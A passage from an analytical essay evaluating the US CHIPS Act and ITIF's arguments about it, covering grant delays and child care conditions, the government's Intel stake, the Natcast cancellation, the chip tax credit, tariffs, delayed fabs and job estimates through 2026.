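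The department argued that child care would let more people, especially women, take the jobs. Skilled workers were scarce, and GAO cites an industry forecast that more than half of the new chip jobs expected by 2030 might go unfilled. Todd Fisher, the programme's chief investment officer, pointed out that Micron was already building a large child care centre in Boise, and that chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea had them too. These examples show that child care can help a fab recruit, but they also suggest that some companies would provide it without a rule.

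Ezell had warned in 2022 against attaching social goals to the grants, and in February 2024 ITIF blamed such terms for slowing the programme. Besides child care, it objected to questions about affordable housing and American-made steel. By then the department had announced only two preliminary awards, of $35 million and $162 million. ITIF wrote that the office had paid out "only a small fraction" of its funds, but the office did not make its first final manufacturing award until September 2024.

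ITIF's *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies*, published in August 2025, returned to the complaint, saying that the Biden administration had awarded "well over 90 percent" of the grants by the time it left office in January 2025 but paid only $4.3 billion. The percentage looks slightly high, since GAO put awards at 89 percent of the available grant money in July 2025, when payments had reached $6 billion.

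The gap between the two figures is poor evidence against the child care rule. The department made most of its awards between September 2024 and January 2025, and the milestones for payment run until 2033, so most of the money would have been unpaid in January 2025 whatever the contracts said about child care. The delay came earlier, in the two years before the first final award.

GAO's reports do not explain that delay, so the most detailed evidence comes from the former officials, who have their own record to defend. Schmidt said he spent hundreds of hours negotiating with companies and perhaps 30 minutes on child care. According to the officials, companies applied later than expected, with Intel's last application arriving around September 2023. The two sides then spent months arguing over the size and timing of the grants. After that, they had to settle the contracts, in which companies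 wanted to limit the government's power to stop payments or take money back.

The officials admitted that some federal rules caused serious delays. The worst was the Davis-Bacon Act, a 1931 law that requires contractors on federally funded construction to pay the local prevailing wage. Many companies had started building before they won a grant, so they had to check what contractors had already paid workers. Schmidt said this could mean tracing 20,000 workers who had left the site. ITIF had warned of the same problem in February 2024. Ezell's preference for "shovel-ready" projects would have made this problem more common, because those projects were the most likely to have started before winning a grant.

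ITIF also worried that environmental reviews would delay projects. CSIS's *Implementing CHIPS* estimated that each year of delay could add about $1 billion to the cost of Intel's $20 billion Ohio project. Congress eventually exempted most of the projects from these reviews. ITIF was right that federal conditions slowed the grants, but it probably blamed the child care requirement too much.

Some companies did have binding child care obligations. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes changes to the workforce terms of nine companies' awards, including the removal of child care requirements. The removal doesn't show whether those requirements had delayed any contract.

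### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's grants into an investment. Intel gave the government 9.9 percent of its shares, then valued at $8.9 billion. In return, the Commerce Department removed the remaining milestones from Intel's six projects. It agreed to treat each project as complete once Intel had spent the amount of the grant on eligible costs, and decided Intel had already done so. Intel has now received its full $7.865 billion. The deal also covered money due to Intel under Secure Enclave, a separate programme to make chips for the military.

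The administration argued that taxpayers should get a return on their money, much as Sanders had in 2022. So far they have, on paper. The stake was worth about $36 billion in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026), and GAO valued it at $44.6 billion in July. Intel's shares later fell by nearly 29 percent in one day. A fall that size from the July price would still leave the government with a stake worth more than $31 billion. But the administration could not have counted on such a rise, and a profit on shares does not show that the deal produced more fabs.

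ITIF objected on 21 August that issuing new shares would dilute the existing ones. Someone who owned 1 percent of Intel would own about 0.9 percent afterwards. Dilution need not hurt shareholders if the company receives a fair price for the new shares, because the payment makes the company more valuable. But Intel was giving up shares for money the government had already promised it, so ITIF was right that this reduced the value of the grant.

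It also claimed that the stake would make it harder or more expensive for Intel to raise capital. This fits badly with Ezell's view in 2022 that chip companies "don't face a financing challenge", though the claims do not strictly contradict each other, because he had said that companies could "generally" raise money and Intel had since run into trouble. Later evidence gives ITIF's claim little support. Intel raised $23 billion by selling stock in mid-August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Intel sued by shareholders following 29% stock plunge* (2026). The sale is an imperfect test, because shareholders allege that Intel was hiding weak computer sales at the time, and Intel might have got a better price without the government's stake.

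Ezell's 2022 distinction between financing and subsidy provides a better objection. If the government buys shares at their full price, it gives a company capital but does nothing to make an American fab cheaper than a Taiwanese one. In a later award, for example, USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, received $277 million in direct funding and gave the government shares valued at the same amount, so the award was an investment with little or no subsidy.

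The missing milestones are a bigger problem. Ezell wrote in 2022 that the "acid test" of the programme was whether companies built fabs in the United States. Intel no longer has to meet the original construction and production targets to keep its grants, and the government can hardly recover money for unfinished projects that it has declared complete. ITIF published its objection before the deal was final and did not discuss the milestones. Intel did get the quick payment with few conditions that ITIF had wanted for chip makers since 2023.

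The deal may also make companies less willing to trust a grant contract, since Intel's terms changed within a year. The former officials told Statecraft that companies had worried about who would run the office in ten years and whether they would still get their money.

Intel may have had little choice. Richard Paisner, a shareholder, sued its directors and the Commerce Department in March 2026, claiming that the board gave in to "extortionary threats" and had no authority to issue the shares (Berg, *Intel Caved To Feds' 'Extortionary' Stock Demand, Suit Says*, 2026). The suit values the shares at $11 billion, more than the official figure. In April the department moved the case from a Delaware state court to a federal one (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026).

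In November 2026, TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* reported on filings in the case suggesting that Intel could not bargain over the stake. *Lawsuit reveals Trump’s alleged strong-arming of Intel* (Morales, 2026) describes an alleged threat of "consequences" if the board refused. If these allegations are true, Intel's consent does not show that the company thought the terms were fair.

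### The National Semiconductor Technology Center

Ezell had asked for $2 billion for the NSTC in 2022. The Commerce Department awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a non-profit set up to run the centre. Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions as members and planned a prototyping plant in Arizona, where members could test new materials and devices before full-scale production.

In August 2025 the department cancelled the award, saying that the creation of Natcast had broken federal law. Natcast laid off its entire staff and closed the next month. In April 2026 the department announced that it would run the centre itself. By May, officials had still not contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation about it, although the law requires all three to be involved. GAO concluded that the change had led to the loss of at least two years of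 planning and $64.1 million.

ITIF's August 2025 article on the Intel stake concerned only the manufacturing grants. The cancellation, though, ended the project closest to what Ezell had proposed for research. Since September 2025 the department has awarded three companies a total of $900 million from the research budget, and it will receive shares in each. One is developing a new light source for chip-printing machines. The light source may prove valuable, but it does not give start-ups a place to make small batches of new chips, which Ezell wanted the centre to provide.

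## Whether the Act worked and went far enough, 2024 to 2026

While companies waited for their grants, ITIF asked Congress to expand the Section 48D tax credit, which companies could get without negotiating. In August 2024 it recommended extending the credit to the end of the decade and broadening it to cover companies that design chips. ITIF's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Need To Be Extended and Broadened* repeated both requests in June 2025. ITIF did not ask Congress on either occasion to fund the science programmes, worth about $200 billion, that the Act had only authorised.

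### A longer and wider tax credit

ITIF thought the credit was more important than the grants, partly because companies could rely on it. A company applying for a grant did not know how much it would get or how long the talks would take, but it knew it would get the credit if it built a fab. ITIF exaggerated slightly when it wrote that companies could claim the credit "as soon as they put a shovel in the ground", because they receive the money only once the plant is in service.

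If the credit's value depends on certainty, the deadline matters a great deal, because companies take years to plan a fab. In 2025, the credit covered only construction begun by the end of 2026, so it could not help a company planning to break ground in 2028. The Building Advanced Semiconductors Investment Credit (BASIC) bill, from Representatives Claudia Tenney, a Republican, and John Mannion, a Democrat, would have kept the credit until the end of the decade and raised it from 25 to 35 percent. The Semiconductor Technology Advancement and Research (STAR) bill would have added a 25 percent credit for research spending on chip design. It would also have extended Section 48D, according to Tom's Hardware's *US introduces act to add tax credits for chip designers*.

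The case for a design credit is weaker than the case for a factory credit. ITIF pointed out that a complex 5-nanometre chip cost more than $540 million to design, and a 2-nanometre one more than $725 million. But high costs alone don't justify a subsidy, and ITIF gave no evidence that design was cheaper abroad or that companies were moving it there. ITIF expected American companies to spend $400 billion to $500 billion on design over ten years. If all of that qualified, the credit would cost $100 billion to $125 billion, about twice what the Act appropriated for chips, and much of it would pay for work companies already planned to do.

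In July 2025 Congress adopted the BASIC bill's higher credit rate but not its later deadline. ITIF later added a note to its August 2024 recommendation saying the new law had "extended" the credit to construction begun by the end of 2026. That was already the deadline, as ITIF had written that spring in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security*.

In the earlier example, $12 billion of qualifying spending now earns a credit of $4.2 billion instead of $3 billion, which leaves the American fab 9 percent more expensive than the Asian one before any grant. Varas and colleagues thought companies would accept a difference of 5 to 10 percent, so on their figures the credit alone may now be enough. But the new rate applies to everything that enters service after 2025, including fabs that companies had started building years before. The increase came too late to affect the decision to build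 those fabs.

In August 2026 Senators Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, called for an extension of the tax credit, according to Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension expansion*. SEMI (2026), a trade body for companies that supply and run chip factories, applauded their call on 6 August. In mid-November the credit was still due to end on 31 December. Fabs begun by then will keep the credit even if they open years later, so its expiry would affect only projects that start afterwards.

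On 12 November, Michel (2026) urged Congress in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* to let the credit lapse. Michel, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, called this the easiest way to stop subsidising data centres and the AI build-out. The credit subsidises data centres only indirectly. The money goes to chip factories, and data centres benefit only if chips become cheaper or easier to get. When chips are scarce, manufacturers can keep most of the benefit. OpenAI sought a direct subsidy in October 2025, when it asked the government to extend the credit to data centres and parts for the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025).

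### Repeal and tariffs

President Trump wanted to abolish the Act. On 4 March 2025 he told Congress that it was a "horrible, horrible thing", that companies took the money without spending it, and that whatever was left should be used to reduce the national debt. He argued that tariffs would make companies build in America without subsidies. The day before the speech, TSMC had announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard.

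Ezell responded in TRT World's *US semiconductor industry faces uncertainty as Trump throws shade at CHIPS Act* (2025). He said companies needed "certainty, predictability, and stability" before they would invest, and that a tariff on chips would raise the cost of everything from data centres to cars. He thought the administration would probably delay grant payments or change the terms rather than cancel grants. This was a good prediction for the factory grants. The administration rewrote Intel's terms that August, and by July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or reduced. But twelve companies with preliminary agreements from the Biden years still had no final award in June 2026.

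ITIF estimated that a 25 percent tariff on all imported chips would cost the average American $156 in the first year, or more than $50 billion nationwide. This seems too high. The United States imported $62 billion worth of chips in the year ITIF used, so the tariff would have added at most about $14 billion to their cost. ITIF based its estimate on research into how computing and communications equipment raises productivity, but chips are only part of the cost of that equipment.

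ITIF had a better argument about exports. A tariff makes imported chips more expensive in the United States but doesn't help an American fab sell in Europe or Asia. A tax credit lowers the cost of every chip the fab makes, wherever it is sold. Six large American chip companies made 68 percent of their sales abroad.

Still, TSMC's announcement is some evidence for Trump's view. TSMC promised the extra $100 billion without a larger grant, so its grant fell below 4 percent of its planned investment. The threat of tariffs may have contributed, but the tax credit and demand for AI chips may have too.

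In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on a limited set of advanced AI chips meant for re-export to China. In a statement published by ITIF, Ezell agreed that America made too few chips and praised the administration's tax and permitting changes, but said tariffs were "not the right way" to fix the problem. He was relieved that the tariff was narrow and warned against a broader one. The tariff is a weak test of Trump's theory, because taxing chips bound for China gives companies little reason to build fabs in the United States.

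### What was supposed to follow the Act

Ezell had set out a broader programme before the Act passed, in *When the Chips Are Down* (Bean and Ezell, 2021), an article written with Jeffrey Bean for the security publication *War on the Rocks*. They wanted Congress to fund the grants and thought a tax credit would probably be needed too. They also wanted a joint system with allies for controlling exports of chipmaking machines, and immigration rules that would let foreign engineers stay. They argued that the Pentagon should test chips after delivery instead of depending only on approved factories, so that it could also buy from South Korea, Japan and Taiwan.

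Three years later the magazine asked Bean and Ezell to look back. In *Policy Priorities for Sustaining U.S. Semiconductor Leadership*, they called the Act a real achievement but "only the very first leg of a long competition". They singled out the awards to BAE Systems and Microchip, for older types of chip used in defence, as critical for the next stage. BAE got its $36 million, but Microchip still had no final award in June 2026. Bean and Ezell also singled out the National Semiconductor Technology Center as critical, but its operator lost its funding in 2025.

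About 79 percent of the money in the final factory awards went to leading-edge chips and only 10 percent to current-generation and mature ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. So the government gave the most support to the part of the industry that AI companies were also most eager to pay for.

The length of the competition depends partly on how much China spends, and Ezell's figures for that spending have been inconsistent. The 2021 article said China had allocated nearly $1.6 trillion to its chip industry since 2014. ITIF's 2025 comments, citing the Commerce Department, put the total at about $150 billion over a decade. The lower figure is much easier to believe and is still nearly three times what the CHIPS Act appropriated.

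### "A smashing success"

ITIF declared the Act "a smashing success" in June 2025. It wrote that the Act had helped stimulate $540 billion of investment in 28 states, including 17 new fabs. It also wrote that the United States would have 28 percent of the world's advanced logic capacity by 2032 and that the projects would support more than 500,000 jobs. The investment figure is a total of what companies have announced, not what they have built, and the capacity and jobs figures are forecasts.

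Announcements commit companies to very little, and some of these plans stretch into the 2030s, but statistics on actual spending show a boom. Adjusted for inflation, private investment in factory buildings of all kinds rose from $70 billion a year in mid-2021 to almost $150 billion by mid-2024 and then levelled off, according to *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025). However, those figures also include battery and other clean-energy plants, which had their own subsidies.

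The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that almost all the growth in American manufacturing capacity has been in computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, and that capacity in the rest of manufacturing is still below its pre-pandemic level. That is encouraging for Ezell, but it doesn't show how much of the growth was in chips or what caused it.

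The 28 percent forecast, from BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), covers all logic chips below 10 nanometres. The newest generation was already at 2 nanometres in 2025, so much of the capacity counted as advanced will be several generations old by 2032.

Under the same forecast, the American share of world capacity for all chips would rise from 10 percent in 2022 to 14 percent in 2032, compared with 8 percent if the government had done nothing. American capacity would triple, but world capacity would more than double, so the United States would recover only four of the 27 percentage points it had lost since 1990. In 2020, Varas and colleagues had similarly forecast that a $50 billion programme would bring the share to 13 or 14 percent by 2030.

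### Late fabs

Several of the biggest projects are behind schedule. The Congressional Research Service collected the companies' dates for starting production or opening, and the reasons those dates changed.

| Project | Original date | Later date | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Slow grants |
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few skilled workers to install equipment |
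| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertainty about the grant; later, AI demand sped it up |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Weak demand |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies |
| Amkor, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | Move to a different site |

Slow grants explain only some of these delays. Ezell treats the cost gap as the main obstacle to building in America, but a company that can afford a fab may still lack people to build it or customers for its chips. The clearest case is Intel's Ohio project, which ITIF cited in 2022 as evidence that incentives work. Intel later won the largest direct grant of any company, partly for Ohio, yet in July 2025 it was still warning that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. Construction was continuing as of June 2026.

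### Jobs

ITIF's figure of more than 500,000 jobs consists of 68,000 in chip facilities, 122,000 in construction and over 320,000 elsewhere, such as at suppliers and in shops where the new workers spend their wages. In June 2025, ITIF described these as jobs the announced projects were expected to create and support. By March 2026, ITIF's *CHIPS Act Generated Jobs in Affected Counties* (2026) was describing the over 500,000 jobs in an industry estimate as already existing.

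Erten and her colleagues estimated the Act's effect on employment by the end of 2024. They compared 149 counties that already had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech industries but no chip makers. If employment in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opened between them is the effect of the legislation. The chip counties gained an average of 110 chip jobs each, an increase of 12.7 percent. In a second comparison, 83 counties with fabs gained 180 chip jobs each relative to counties that had chip facilities but no fab.

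Multiplying by the number of counties gives 15,000 to 16,000 new jobs in the chip industry. Erten and colleagues also estimated 15,000 to 30,000 jobs in related sectors such as construction, but found no clear effect on total employment in the counties. (ITIF's summary wrongly presents the 11.8 percent rise in chip jobs in the fab counties as a rise in all county employment.)

Those 15,000 to 16,000 jobs are best compared with ITIF's 68,000, since both figures are for direct jobs. The first figure could still grow considerably, because most fabs were unfinished in 2024. But job creation was never the best argument for the Act, and Erten and colleagues call the effect "modest" for the money involved.

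### Subsidies or AI demand

Hiring began to rise in June 2021, when the Senate passed its version of the bill, more than a year before the Act became law. Erten and colleagues think companies expected the subsidies and acted early. This is plausible, but the worldwide chip shortage in 2021 also gave fabs a reason to hire, whether or not Congress acted. Other high-tech industries did not have the same boom in orders, so comparing hiring in chip counties with hiring in those industries would not remove the effect of the shortage. Comparing counties with and without fabs helps, but probably not enough, because the fabs themselves were short of capacity.

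The AI boom makes the effect of the subsidies even harder to isolate. World chip sales in March 2026 were 79 percent higher than a year earlier, and companies would be building fabs somewhere even if no government paid them. Todd Fisher, who ran the investment side of the CHIPS Program Office, says in the interview *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* that the American build-out was "definitely not baked in", since Congress passed the Act before ChatGPT existed. He is right that AI cannot explain why Samsung chose Texas in 2021 or Intel chose Ohio in 2022, but AI could explain much of what companies have added since.

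The American share of investment is a better test of the Act's effect, because AI demand gives companies a reason to build more fabs, but not necessarily in the United States. BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that the United States would attract 28 percent of the world's investment in chip production between 2024 and 2032, compared with 9 percent without the Act, according to Converge Digest's *Semiconductor Industry Association Projects Rapid Expansion in U.S. Capacity*. By that forecast, about two-thirds of the American investment would be due to the Act.

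More recent figures suggest a smaller effect. SEMI expects companies to spend $149 billion on equipment for 300-millimetre wafer fabs in 2026 and $227 billion in 2029, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). The Americas' part of this is $18.1 billion in 2026 and $40.6 billion in 2029, or 12 and 18 percent of the totals, according to 박's *AI 대호황에 반도체 장비투자 쑥…올해 1490억달러* (2026), on a South Korean news site.

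If the United States would have had a 9 percent share without the Act, the Act accounts for about a quarter of the 2026 spending and half of the 2029 spending. These estimates are rough because SEMI's figures cover all of the Americas and exclude buildings, and the 9 percent is an industry guess. Still, they suggest that the Act brought in substantial investment and that the industry's forecast of its effect was too optimistic.

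SEMI also expects companies to start building three fabs in the United States in 2026 and four in 2027. If companies needed the credit and expected it to end, they would probably rush to break ground before the deadline and start fewer fabs afterwards. SEMI may have assumed that Congress will extend the credit, but its forecast gives some support to Michel and others who want it to lapse.

The case for extending the credit is better for mature chips, because AI demand gives companies much less reason to build new fabs for them. TSMC reportedly plans to make fewer mature chips so it can make more leading-edge ones, and other large manufacturers have signalled similar cuts. The Congressional Research Service suggests extending the credit as one way to support mature-chip production. A credit limited to mature chips would cost less than the extension ITIF wants, and less of it would go to fabs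 that AI companies' orders can pay for.
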